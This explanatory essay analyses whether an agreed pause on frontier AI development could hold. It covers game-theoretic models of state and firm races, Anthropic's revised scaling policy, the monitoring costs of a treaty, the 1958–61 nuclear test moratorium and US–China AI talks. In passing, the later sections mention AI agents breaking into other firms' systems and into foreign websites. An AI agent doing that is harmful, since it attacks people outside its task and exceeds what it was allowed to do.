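The dilemma depends on a lone advance being fairly safe. Gan puts its risk at half that of a race. If the danger came from the technology itself and not from haste, a country advancing alone would run the same 40 percent risk as two racing countries. A secret advance would then be worth 2.2, and waiting while the rival advanced would be worth 0.4. The other two values would stay at 2.5 and 1.0.

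Neither country would now cheat a partner it trusted to pause, since cheating would bring it 2.2 rather than the 2.5 it gets from cooperating. But each would still rather race than be the only one to pause. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Each hunter should hunt whatever the other hunts.

With the other values unchanged, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the risk of a lone advance passes 34 percent. Even when that risk is 40 percent, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to pause too. Two governments that both wanted a pause could therefore end up racing because each thought the other was as likely to cheat as not.

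Making the prize smaller can instead produce a game of *chicken*, in which each country hopes to advance while the other holds back. Suppose the risks are the original ones but control is worth 2.4 instead of 4. A secret advance still beats a joint pause, by 1.92 to 1.78, but a country whose rival advances now does better by waiting (0.60) than by racing (0.52). If control is worth less than 2, each country pauses whatever the other does.

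### A race between two states

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman started this line of work with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, rival teams can give up safety for speed, and competition leads them to do so. Knowing more about each other's progress can make this worse. Roussel and colleagues keep the trade-off between safety and speed but reduce it to a choice between racing and pausing. Unlike the earlier model, theirs allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race.

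Their model has two states, a leader and a follower, and four variables.

- The *capability gap* (Δ) is how far the leader is ahead.
- The *winner's advantage* (W) runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence* (C) falls on both states. The unit of measurement is the value of winning safely.
- *Technological uncertainty* (σ) is how unsure the states are that superintelligence is possible. The higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins.

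If the winner keeps control of its AI, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. If the winner loses control, both get −C. A winner that raced loses control 15 percent of the time, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and a winner that paused never does. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 if σ is 0.1. For two evenly matched states, that raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

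A joint pause is stable if, for each state,

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × Q − 1

where Q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The table applies the model to two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. These inputs are as hypothetical as Gan's.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
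| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Depends on trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause |

C measures how much worse it is to lose control of AI than to lose to the rival. When C is 1, losing control is as far below defeat as victory is above it, and the states face a prisoner's dilemma. When C is at least 1.6, neither state would break a joint pause, and they face a stag hunt. When C is at least 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races, because pausing leaves some chance that the careful side wins.

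Between those limits, the trust the states need falls quickly as C rises. If C is 2, a state should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 79 percent chance that its rival will. A 48 percent chance is enough if C is 3, and a 13 percent chance is enough if C is 6.

When one rival is ahead, the follower has more to gain from cutting corners than the leader does. The next table shows the values of C that produce each outcome.

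| Gap (leader's chance of winning) | Both race | Depends on trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (50%) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 (73%) | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 (88%) | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a small lead makes racing more tempting than no lead, since both states race up to a C of 2.8 instead of 1.6. This contradicts their claim that the temptation peaks when the states are level. With a large lead, the leader has enough of a margin to pause even if the follower doesn't, and the follower may use the pause to catch up.

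A joint pause is easier to keep when the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. If W falls to 0.7, two evenly matched states can keep the pause once C reaches about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty to 0.2 has nearly the same effect, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances of winning.

The model's main weakness is that when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and always does so safely. A real moratorium would postpone the benefits, perhaps for decades, and might not make the technology perfectly safe, so a government would find it less attractive than these figures imply. In the model, the states also choose only once, so neither can respond if the other cheats.

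Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would raise C. They cite a 2023 open letter, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the Bletchley Park summit, where 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. This is good evidence that worry has spread, but it does not show whether any government's C is nearer 0.5 or 5. Governments can also become more worried about AI and about their rivals at the same time. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Roussel and colleagues' paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

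### A race between two firms

Like real companies, the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can speed up or slow down at any time and respond to each other. Safety advances at a fraction g of racing speed, and the danger depends on how far the leader's capability exceeds it. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The firms care only about profits, so any concern for the rest of humanity would make them more willing to hold back.

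In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the follower races until it draws level with the leader. The leader races to a chosen distance beyond safety, which may be zero, and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up with them, both advance at the speed of safety. The leader gives up its lead, and in return its rival also slows down.

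Whether selfish firms would hold back depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh express this danger as an *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. They look for *equilibria*, in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), perpetual racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
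- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

These limits are the hazard levels that equal the profit growth a firm gives up by pacing. If both firms slow down, each gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than that, both would rather race than pace together. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival does not slow down in return. Between the two limits, the firms are in something like a stag hunt, since both prefer joint pacing but neither wants to slow down alone.

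In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and safety moves at half the racing speed, so the limits are 0.5 and 1.0. For two firms level with safety at an effective hazard of 0.9, joint pacing is worth 0.40 times their current rate of profit and racing is worth 0.345. But a firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race regardless gets only 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up, so it races too. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small difference in payoff can keep a race going.

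Firms in this middle range can hold each other to pacing by threatening to race forever if any firm breaks it. The threat gets weaker the longer a firm can hide its progress.

Racing can also be the only possible outcome. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for two firms that start level with safety, if the effective hazard λ is below the lower limit and the rate r at which the firms discount future profits is high enough that r + λ > (α² + β²)/(α − β). No system of promises and threats can then produce restraint. Firms that think the danger is small and care mainly about near-term profits would be in this position.

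Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with safety then gives up very little growth. If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as a firm gets ahead of safety, fast enough safety progress also eliminates the racing equilibrium. But if the hazard rises in proportion to how far ahead the firm is, faster safety research makes racing safer too, because a racing firm pulls away from safety more slowly. The extra profit from racing and the extra danger then shrink together, so racing can remain each firm's best reply to a racing rival.

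With the same example's profit and discount rates, racing remains an equilibrium as long as the hazard rises by no more than about 7.5 per unit of distance. That threshold falls as safety progress approaches racing speed, but not below 4. Funding safety research can therefore make an agreement to slow down easier to reach, but it may not remove the need for one.

Pacing also has to begin while the firms still want to stop. If the leading firm is already far beyond what is safe, a pause would mean a long wait in a dangerous position, so the leader does better to keep racing even though its rival would be willing to cooperate. Gan's argument for acting early is different because it rests on how much danger a month of research can still prevent.

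### What nearness to AGI does to the temptation

As developers get close to AGI, the reward for reaching it first and the perceived danger both grow. The reward gives them more reason to race and the danger more reason to hold back. Gan's formulas give a rough idea of how these incentives balance.

If the value of control doubles from 4 to 8, the minimum risk at which a country prefers a joint pause to advancing alone rises from 34 to 43 percent. This threshold never exceeds 55 percent, however large the prize. A joint pause offers half of the control with a 90 percent chance of survival, which is worth 45 percent of the prize. Trying for all of it is a worse choice if the chance of survival is below 45 percent.

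The 55 percent limit assumes that each country expects half of the control if both pause. A follower that expected only a third could be tempted by a very large prize at risks of up to 70 percent, while a leader that expected two thirds could be tempted only at risks of up to 40 percent. Followers may therefore be harder than leaders to keep in an agreement as AGI approaches, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

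Fear of catastrophe can also weaken an agreement. In Gan's takeoff scenario, a race between the two countries carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the original values, racing is then worth −0.2, while waiting as the rival advances is worth at least 0. A country that caught its rival cheating would therefore do better to keep waiting than to race. A rival that understood this would have less reason to keep the agreement, at least until safety research made a race less dangerous.

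Being close to AGI also removes doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. The table shows how this affects two evenly matched states in Roussel and colleagues' model, with W = 1.

| Technological uncertainty (σ) | C needed for a joint pause to be stable | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 53 |

Less uncertainty makes a joint pause somewhat harder to keep, but it makes unilateral restraint almost impossible, because a state that pauses alone is then nearly certain to lose. If that is right, developers who once promised to stop regardless of what their rivals did should make those promises conditional on their rivals stopping too.

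### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development in February 2026. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which set out the safeguards a model had to have at each level of capability. A passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* says the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February revision the most significant update to the policy so far.

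Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits the company to delaying a "highly capable" model in two situations. The term currently means a model that could make two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, happen in one.

- *Anthropic is well ahead.* If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends once Anthropic believes it no longer has a significant lead.
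- *Its rivals are careful.* If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

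Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the tests were too ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly. Finally, one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards for stronger models alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that the highest standard of protection against theft is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies.

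Critics think Anthropic gave up too much. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company is basically abandoning hard commitments and will instead rely on arguments that it finds reasonable. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead may also seldom apply, because the leading American companies are closely matched and Anthropic decides whether its own lead is significant.

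The old promise was less firm than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post giving the personal views of someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this reading, Anthropic has made an existing condition explicit. But outsiders who took the earlier promise as binding, including rivals deciding whether to make their own, now have less to rely on.

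The new commitments partly resemble what the models recommend. In both models, a leader can have good reason to pause while its rival catches up. However, Fudenberg and Koh's pacing continues once the firms are level, while Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to delay if it is level with a careless rival. That may be when a pause is most needed, because two companies would be developing dangerous AI and neither would have time to spare.

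Anthropic has nevertheless held back since then, although no promise required it to. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. It held back Mythos and later delayed pretraining its next model, and OpenAI twice paused some of its training. Neither company would hold back in a strict prisoner's dilemma, but these pauses were short, and a company whose agents break into other firms' systems has its own reasons to stop and fix those agents.

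A voluntary pause does less to solve a problem of trust than a dependable promise does, because rivals cannot rely on it when they plan. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals could help if other companies made the same one. But it applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model can show that its risks are contained, so a single such competitor that cannot show this releases Anthropic from the promise.

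## How long an agreed pause can hold

Companies can't rely much on a promise that a rival can withdraw, so a long pause would probably need an agreement between governments, with inspections. Even a good agreement gets harder to keep over time, including when both sides appear to be complying. Chip stocks keep growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumed development would need less and less time to pull ahead. Gan has modelled how long two rival countries could keep such an agreement going. The numbers are again illustrative judgements, not measurements.

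### What the second country adds

In Gan's scenario, a race between the two countries has an 80 percent probability of catastrophe. If both pause for 12 months and continue safety research, the probability falls to 27 percent. If only the leader paused for that long, it would fall to 29 percent, so the rival's participation lowers the risk only slightly in the first year. It matters more afterwards, because a leader pausing alone would have to resume development, while a joint pause can continue. The probability is 7 percent after a joint pause of 24 months, 2.3 percent after 36 and 1.5 percent after 48.

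These figures still rest on the assumption that the first country to finish the takeoff period ends the danger for both. Without that assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 percent probability of catastrophe, because the follower must complete its own takeoff period with much less safety knowledge. If the assumption holds but the takeoff period lasts 36 months, the same pause leaves a 26 percent probability.

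### Why the response window shrinks

Suppose both countries halt capability research while the follower is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's halted programme. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

If both countries keep the agreement for a year, each will have four times as much compute. A secret programme started then would catch up in 8.61 months, and one started after two years would catch up in 5.74 months. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same during the pause, so anyone who judged the leader's safety by that gap would not notice that catching up now takes less time.

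An inspection rule that works in the first year can therefore fail in the second. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to find any secret programme within 12 months of its start. If a programme starts at month 12 and they find it at month 22, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found it.

### What it takes to deter cheating

The response window is useful only if monitoring makes cheating unattractive and imposes a burden that both countries will accept. Gan calculates that burden from the payoffs in the last section, where a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and a race 1.0.

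1. *The chance of detection.* If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both are in a race. With a probability p of timely detection, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p. This falls to 2.5, the value of keeping the agreement, when p is about 32 percent.
2. *The intensity of monitoring.* Let m be the rate at which inspectors find a secret programme, per month. The chance that they find it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32 percent, mw has to be at least 0.383.
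3. *The most each country will pay.* Monitoring costs each country 27m in the example. Each gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556.
4. *The shortest workable window.* Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

The table follows the example through a 36-month pause in which the leader can restart at once.

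| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Average time to find a secret programme (months) | Cost of monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than keep paying for enough monitoring.

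The required monitoring looks light, since inspectors could take two and a half years on average to find a secret programme. That is enough because a 32 percent chance of losing the gains deters a government that calculates as Gan assumes. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. The agreement in this example therefore removes the motive to cheat but offers little protection if a government misjudges its interests.

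### What makes an agreement last longer

The next table shows how Gan's date moves when one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | No agreement at any date |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
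| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of every 6 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The takeoff period lasts 36 months | 19.1 |

Halving the cost of monitoring makes an agreement workable with a window of only 3.45 months. The agreement then lasts until month 31.8, when a secret programme could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart. Doubling the cost requires a window of almost 14 months, more than the leader has even on the first day.

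How quickly the leader can restart is nearly as important. Each month it needs to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. If it needs more than about five months, no agreement is possible at this monitoring cost.

An agreement could also require the leader and the follower to do the same safety research, and let inspectors check that they do. Normally the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. In the scenario, shared research cuts the probability of catastrophe after a 36-month joint pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, or by about a third. Applying the same cut to the payoffs makes cooperation more valuable, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. A window of 5.44 months is then enough, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Checking the research would make monitoring more expensive, but the agreement would still last longer than it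 would without shared research if the increase is no more than 27 percent.

The length of the takeoff period hardly matters, which helps because forecasts of it vary widely. Two governments could plan inspections without first agreeing on how fast AI will improve.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

The follower in the example gets about 81 percent of its progress by copying the leader. A follower that does more of its own research leaves less time to respond. The agreement lasts until month 8.0 if copying supplies 61 percent of the follower's progress, and until month 2.5 if it supplies 41 percent. If the follower copies nothing, no agreement is workable at the original monitoring cost.

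If two countries have equally strong models, one that starts a secret programme has no gap to close and takes the lead at once. How long an agreement lasts then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement can work. If it takes 12 months, an agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes the full 18 months of the takeoff period, until month 22.8.

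Cheaper monitoring matters most in these cases. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the 4.4-month window is too short for an agreement at the main example's monitoring cost, but long enough at half that cost.

An unequal division of the benefits can also end an agreement early. If the leader gets 55 percent of the control over AI whether the countries race or pause, the follower gains less from keeping the agreement, which then lasts until month 10.8. At 60 percent, it lasts until month 2.9. A leader that wants a longer pause might therefore offer its rival a larger share of what AI eventually produces.

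### An agreement that cannot start at once

The payoffs assume a 10 percent risk of catastrophe under a joint pause and 40 percent in a race, while the takeoff scenario's figures are 2.3 and 80 percent. Gan finds that an agreement based on the scenario's figures cannot work at first. A country that feared a race that much would not resume development if its rival cheated, so no amount of monitoring would deter the rival from cheating.

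Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. After 6.1 months, the threat to restart becomes believable and an agreement can work. But each country also gains less from avoiding a safer race, and the response window keeps shrinking. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 10.4.

Lower risks make the threat to restart more believable but give the countries less to gain from an agreement. If the leader's own takeoff carries a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the first day, but the gains are so small that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. Agreement is therefore easiest when governments strongly fear a race, but not so strongly that they would accept falling behind to avoid one.

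### How far to trust these dates

No evidence supports the values that Gan gives to survival and control, and the dates are sensitive to them. By the same formulas, doubling the value of control from 4 to 8, as might happen close to AGI, would end the agreement at about month 11. The end date also depends on the leader's temptation to cheat. Gan fixes the follower's time to respond to a cheating leader at 12 months, but if that time also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement ends at month 12.4.

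The model covers one review of the agreement at a time. Governments that expected the agreement to collapse at month 19 might start preparing in secret well before then, which would make it collapse sooner. But governments that expected to deal with each other for decades would have more reason to comply.

Gan also assumes that the cost of monitoring stays constant as the number of chips grows and that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Better inspection tools could lower the cost, and a false alarm could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. Finally, racing remains a stable outcome even when an agreement can work. The direction of these results is more reliable than any of the dates.

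### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union once stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, just after completing a series of tests. The other two kept testing, and by autumn the Soviet Union was testing again. Meanwhile, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed on how a network of stations could detect most explosions. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in early November and then stopped.

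The talks dragged on over how many inspections to allow. Eisenhower let his formal commitment lapse at the end of 1959 but promised to give notice before any new test. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

In July 1961, Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear testing would resume. The Soviet Union announced the decision at the end of August, began testing on 1 September, and set off dozens of bombs in about two months, including the most powerful ever exploded. President Kennedy said the following March that the Soviet Union had secretly prepared for many months while still negotiating. The United States tested underground within two weeks of the first Soviet test but did not test in the atmosphere until April 1962, partly because Kennedy hesitated.

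The moratorium lasted about 34 months, much longer than Gan's example would suggest for an agreement without inspectors. This may be partly because a few months of extra tests could not give either side a decisive lead, and because large explosions were easy to detect from abroad. Neither condition clearly holds for AI, where a head start might be worth a great deal and a training run looks much like other work in a data centre.

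Neither side could see the other's preparations. Weapons laboratories kept designing bombs during the moratorium, so the side that first decided to resume testing could move quickly while the other was still organising its response. AI laboratories would similarly keep accumulating chips and methods during a pause. It was also unclear what the ban covered. From 1960, scientists at Los Alamos secretly ran a few dozen experiments with tiny nuclear yields to check that warheads would not explode by accident. The US government thought the moratorium allowed this kind of safety work, but a suspicious rival might have disagreed.

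The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty covered only nuclear tests that each country could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. An AI agreement might likewise start with limits on the largest data centres, which are hard to hide.

### Plan A and a five-year pause

Plan A is the most detailed proposal for an agreed pause. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers behind the plan think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its development until the world is ready. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

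In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, calls a joint system of AI regulation its linchpin. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* compares the system to an arms control deal, which would let each country take time to make its AI safe without worrying that the other was neglecting safety. *A short summary of AI 2040* rejects a complete and permanent pause and supports continued research on aligning and controlling AI.

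The agreement comes in 2029 and the halt in 2035. During the halt, each country declares its compute and opens its research to the other, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training happens only in audited clusters. Gan uses terms like these to judge whether such a pause can last five years, more than three times as long as the main example allows.

Compute would grow about a thousandfold in those five years if it doubled every six months. Gan assumes that a country that cheats can secretly run a full-sized programme. If inspectors could account for most chips, that country could use only the chips it had hidden. The table applies Gan's equations to this case, which the paper does not report. In the table, the two countries are equal, a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, and hidden compute grows as fast as the rest.

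| Hidden compute, as a share of what a full-speed programme would use | Window at the start (months) | After 2 years | After 5 years | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.0 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 10% | 24.7 | 10.1 | 1.6 | 32 |
| 1% | 41.5 | 21.7 | 4.7 | 52 |

For the agreement to last the full five years, inspectors would have to keep any secret programme below about 0.9 percent of a normal one. A party that started cheating in the last seven months could then not gain a decisive lead before the scheduled restart.

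A limit on the total number of chips would do more. If compute stopped growing when the halt began, the window would stay at about 17 months even against a full-sized secret programme. But the countries in Plan A would find such a limit expensive. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, reports that only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario have paid work by the mid-2030s. Much of the economy would therefore depend on adding chips. Better methods could also shorten the window even without more chips.

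The six years before the halt make a limit on chips more important. If the two countries slow AI development from 2029 but keep adding chips, by 2035 they will have far more compute than they needed to reach the level of top human experts. A secret programme could then move very fast from the first day of the halt.

By the same reasoning, open research has mixed effects. It makes a secret programme easier to notice, because inspectors know what researchers are working on. But it also helps the follower catch up with the leader, and evenly matched rivals have less time to respond.

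### What inspectors could check today

Inspectors could already do some of what Plan A requires. Large data centres need huge buildings and power supplies, which are visible in satellite images. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory if the countries that host those companies cooperated. It is harder to find chips that buyers already own, or to tell what a chip is doing.

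In a 2025 RAND working paper, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could eventually use such methods to verify rules on large-scale AI development, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

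The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a much longer halt, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute admits that inspections could leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. It still considers the agreement worthwhile because it thinks a race would be more dangerous.

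Gan's calculation counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the risk of leaks, which is a serious gap. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to reassure one country can expose the other's weaknesses. If American officials thought inspectors would learn how to copy the best models, they might consider monitoring a far greater burden than its budget suggests. Devices that could confirm how a chip was used without revealing the model running on it would reduce that burden.

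### When to agree and when to stop

In Gan's model, the time a pause can hold is counted from when capability research stops. If countries stopped several years before the takeoff period, the agreement might collapse before the danger arrived, unless they also limited compute. This is a stronger objection to a very early halt than the small loss of research productivity discussed earlier.

Waiting until the last moment to pause also has drawbacks. Cheating may become more tempting as AGI approaches, and the follower may rely less on copying the leader. If inspectors start work only when the pause begins, monitoring will be most expensive and the response to cheating slowest just when the agreement needs to work.

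Governments can avoid much of this conflict by agreeing to a pause early and starting it later. They could count chips, test inspection methods and share safety research for years before halting development. The halt could then begin near the start of the takeoff period, with cheap monitoring already in place. Earlier safety research would also help during the first months of the halt, when, by the scenario's figures, a threat to restart is not yet believable. Plan A follows this order, but its halt begins when AI reaches the level of top human experts, which is the end of the takeoff period in Gan's scenario.

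### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments are discussing AI accidents and testing, but not a pause. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping made the dialogue official and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's State Council calls it the AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

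The channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests one trigger for using it could be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be near the most that relations allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

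A reporting channel would do little to stop cheating, since no government would report its own secret programme, but it could prevent one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a small step towards shared safety research, which makes an agreement last longer in Gan's model.

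Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

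Days before the summit, the US government tightened its restrictions on chips, and it is also limiting Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. In Gan's model, slower growth in the follower's compute gives the leader more time to respond, so such controls could help an agreement last. But they also make an agreement harder to reach, and China has threatened to retaliate.

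The governments scheduled the second round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The governments' announced aims do not include limiting training or counting chips. Trump said in November that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, so US policy would have to change before negotiators could discuss the terms of a pause.
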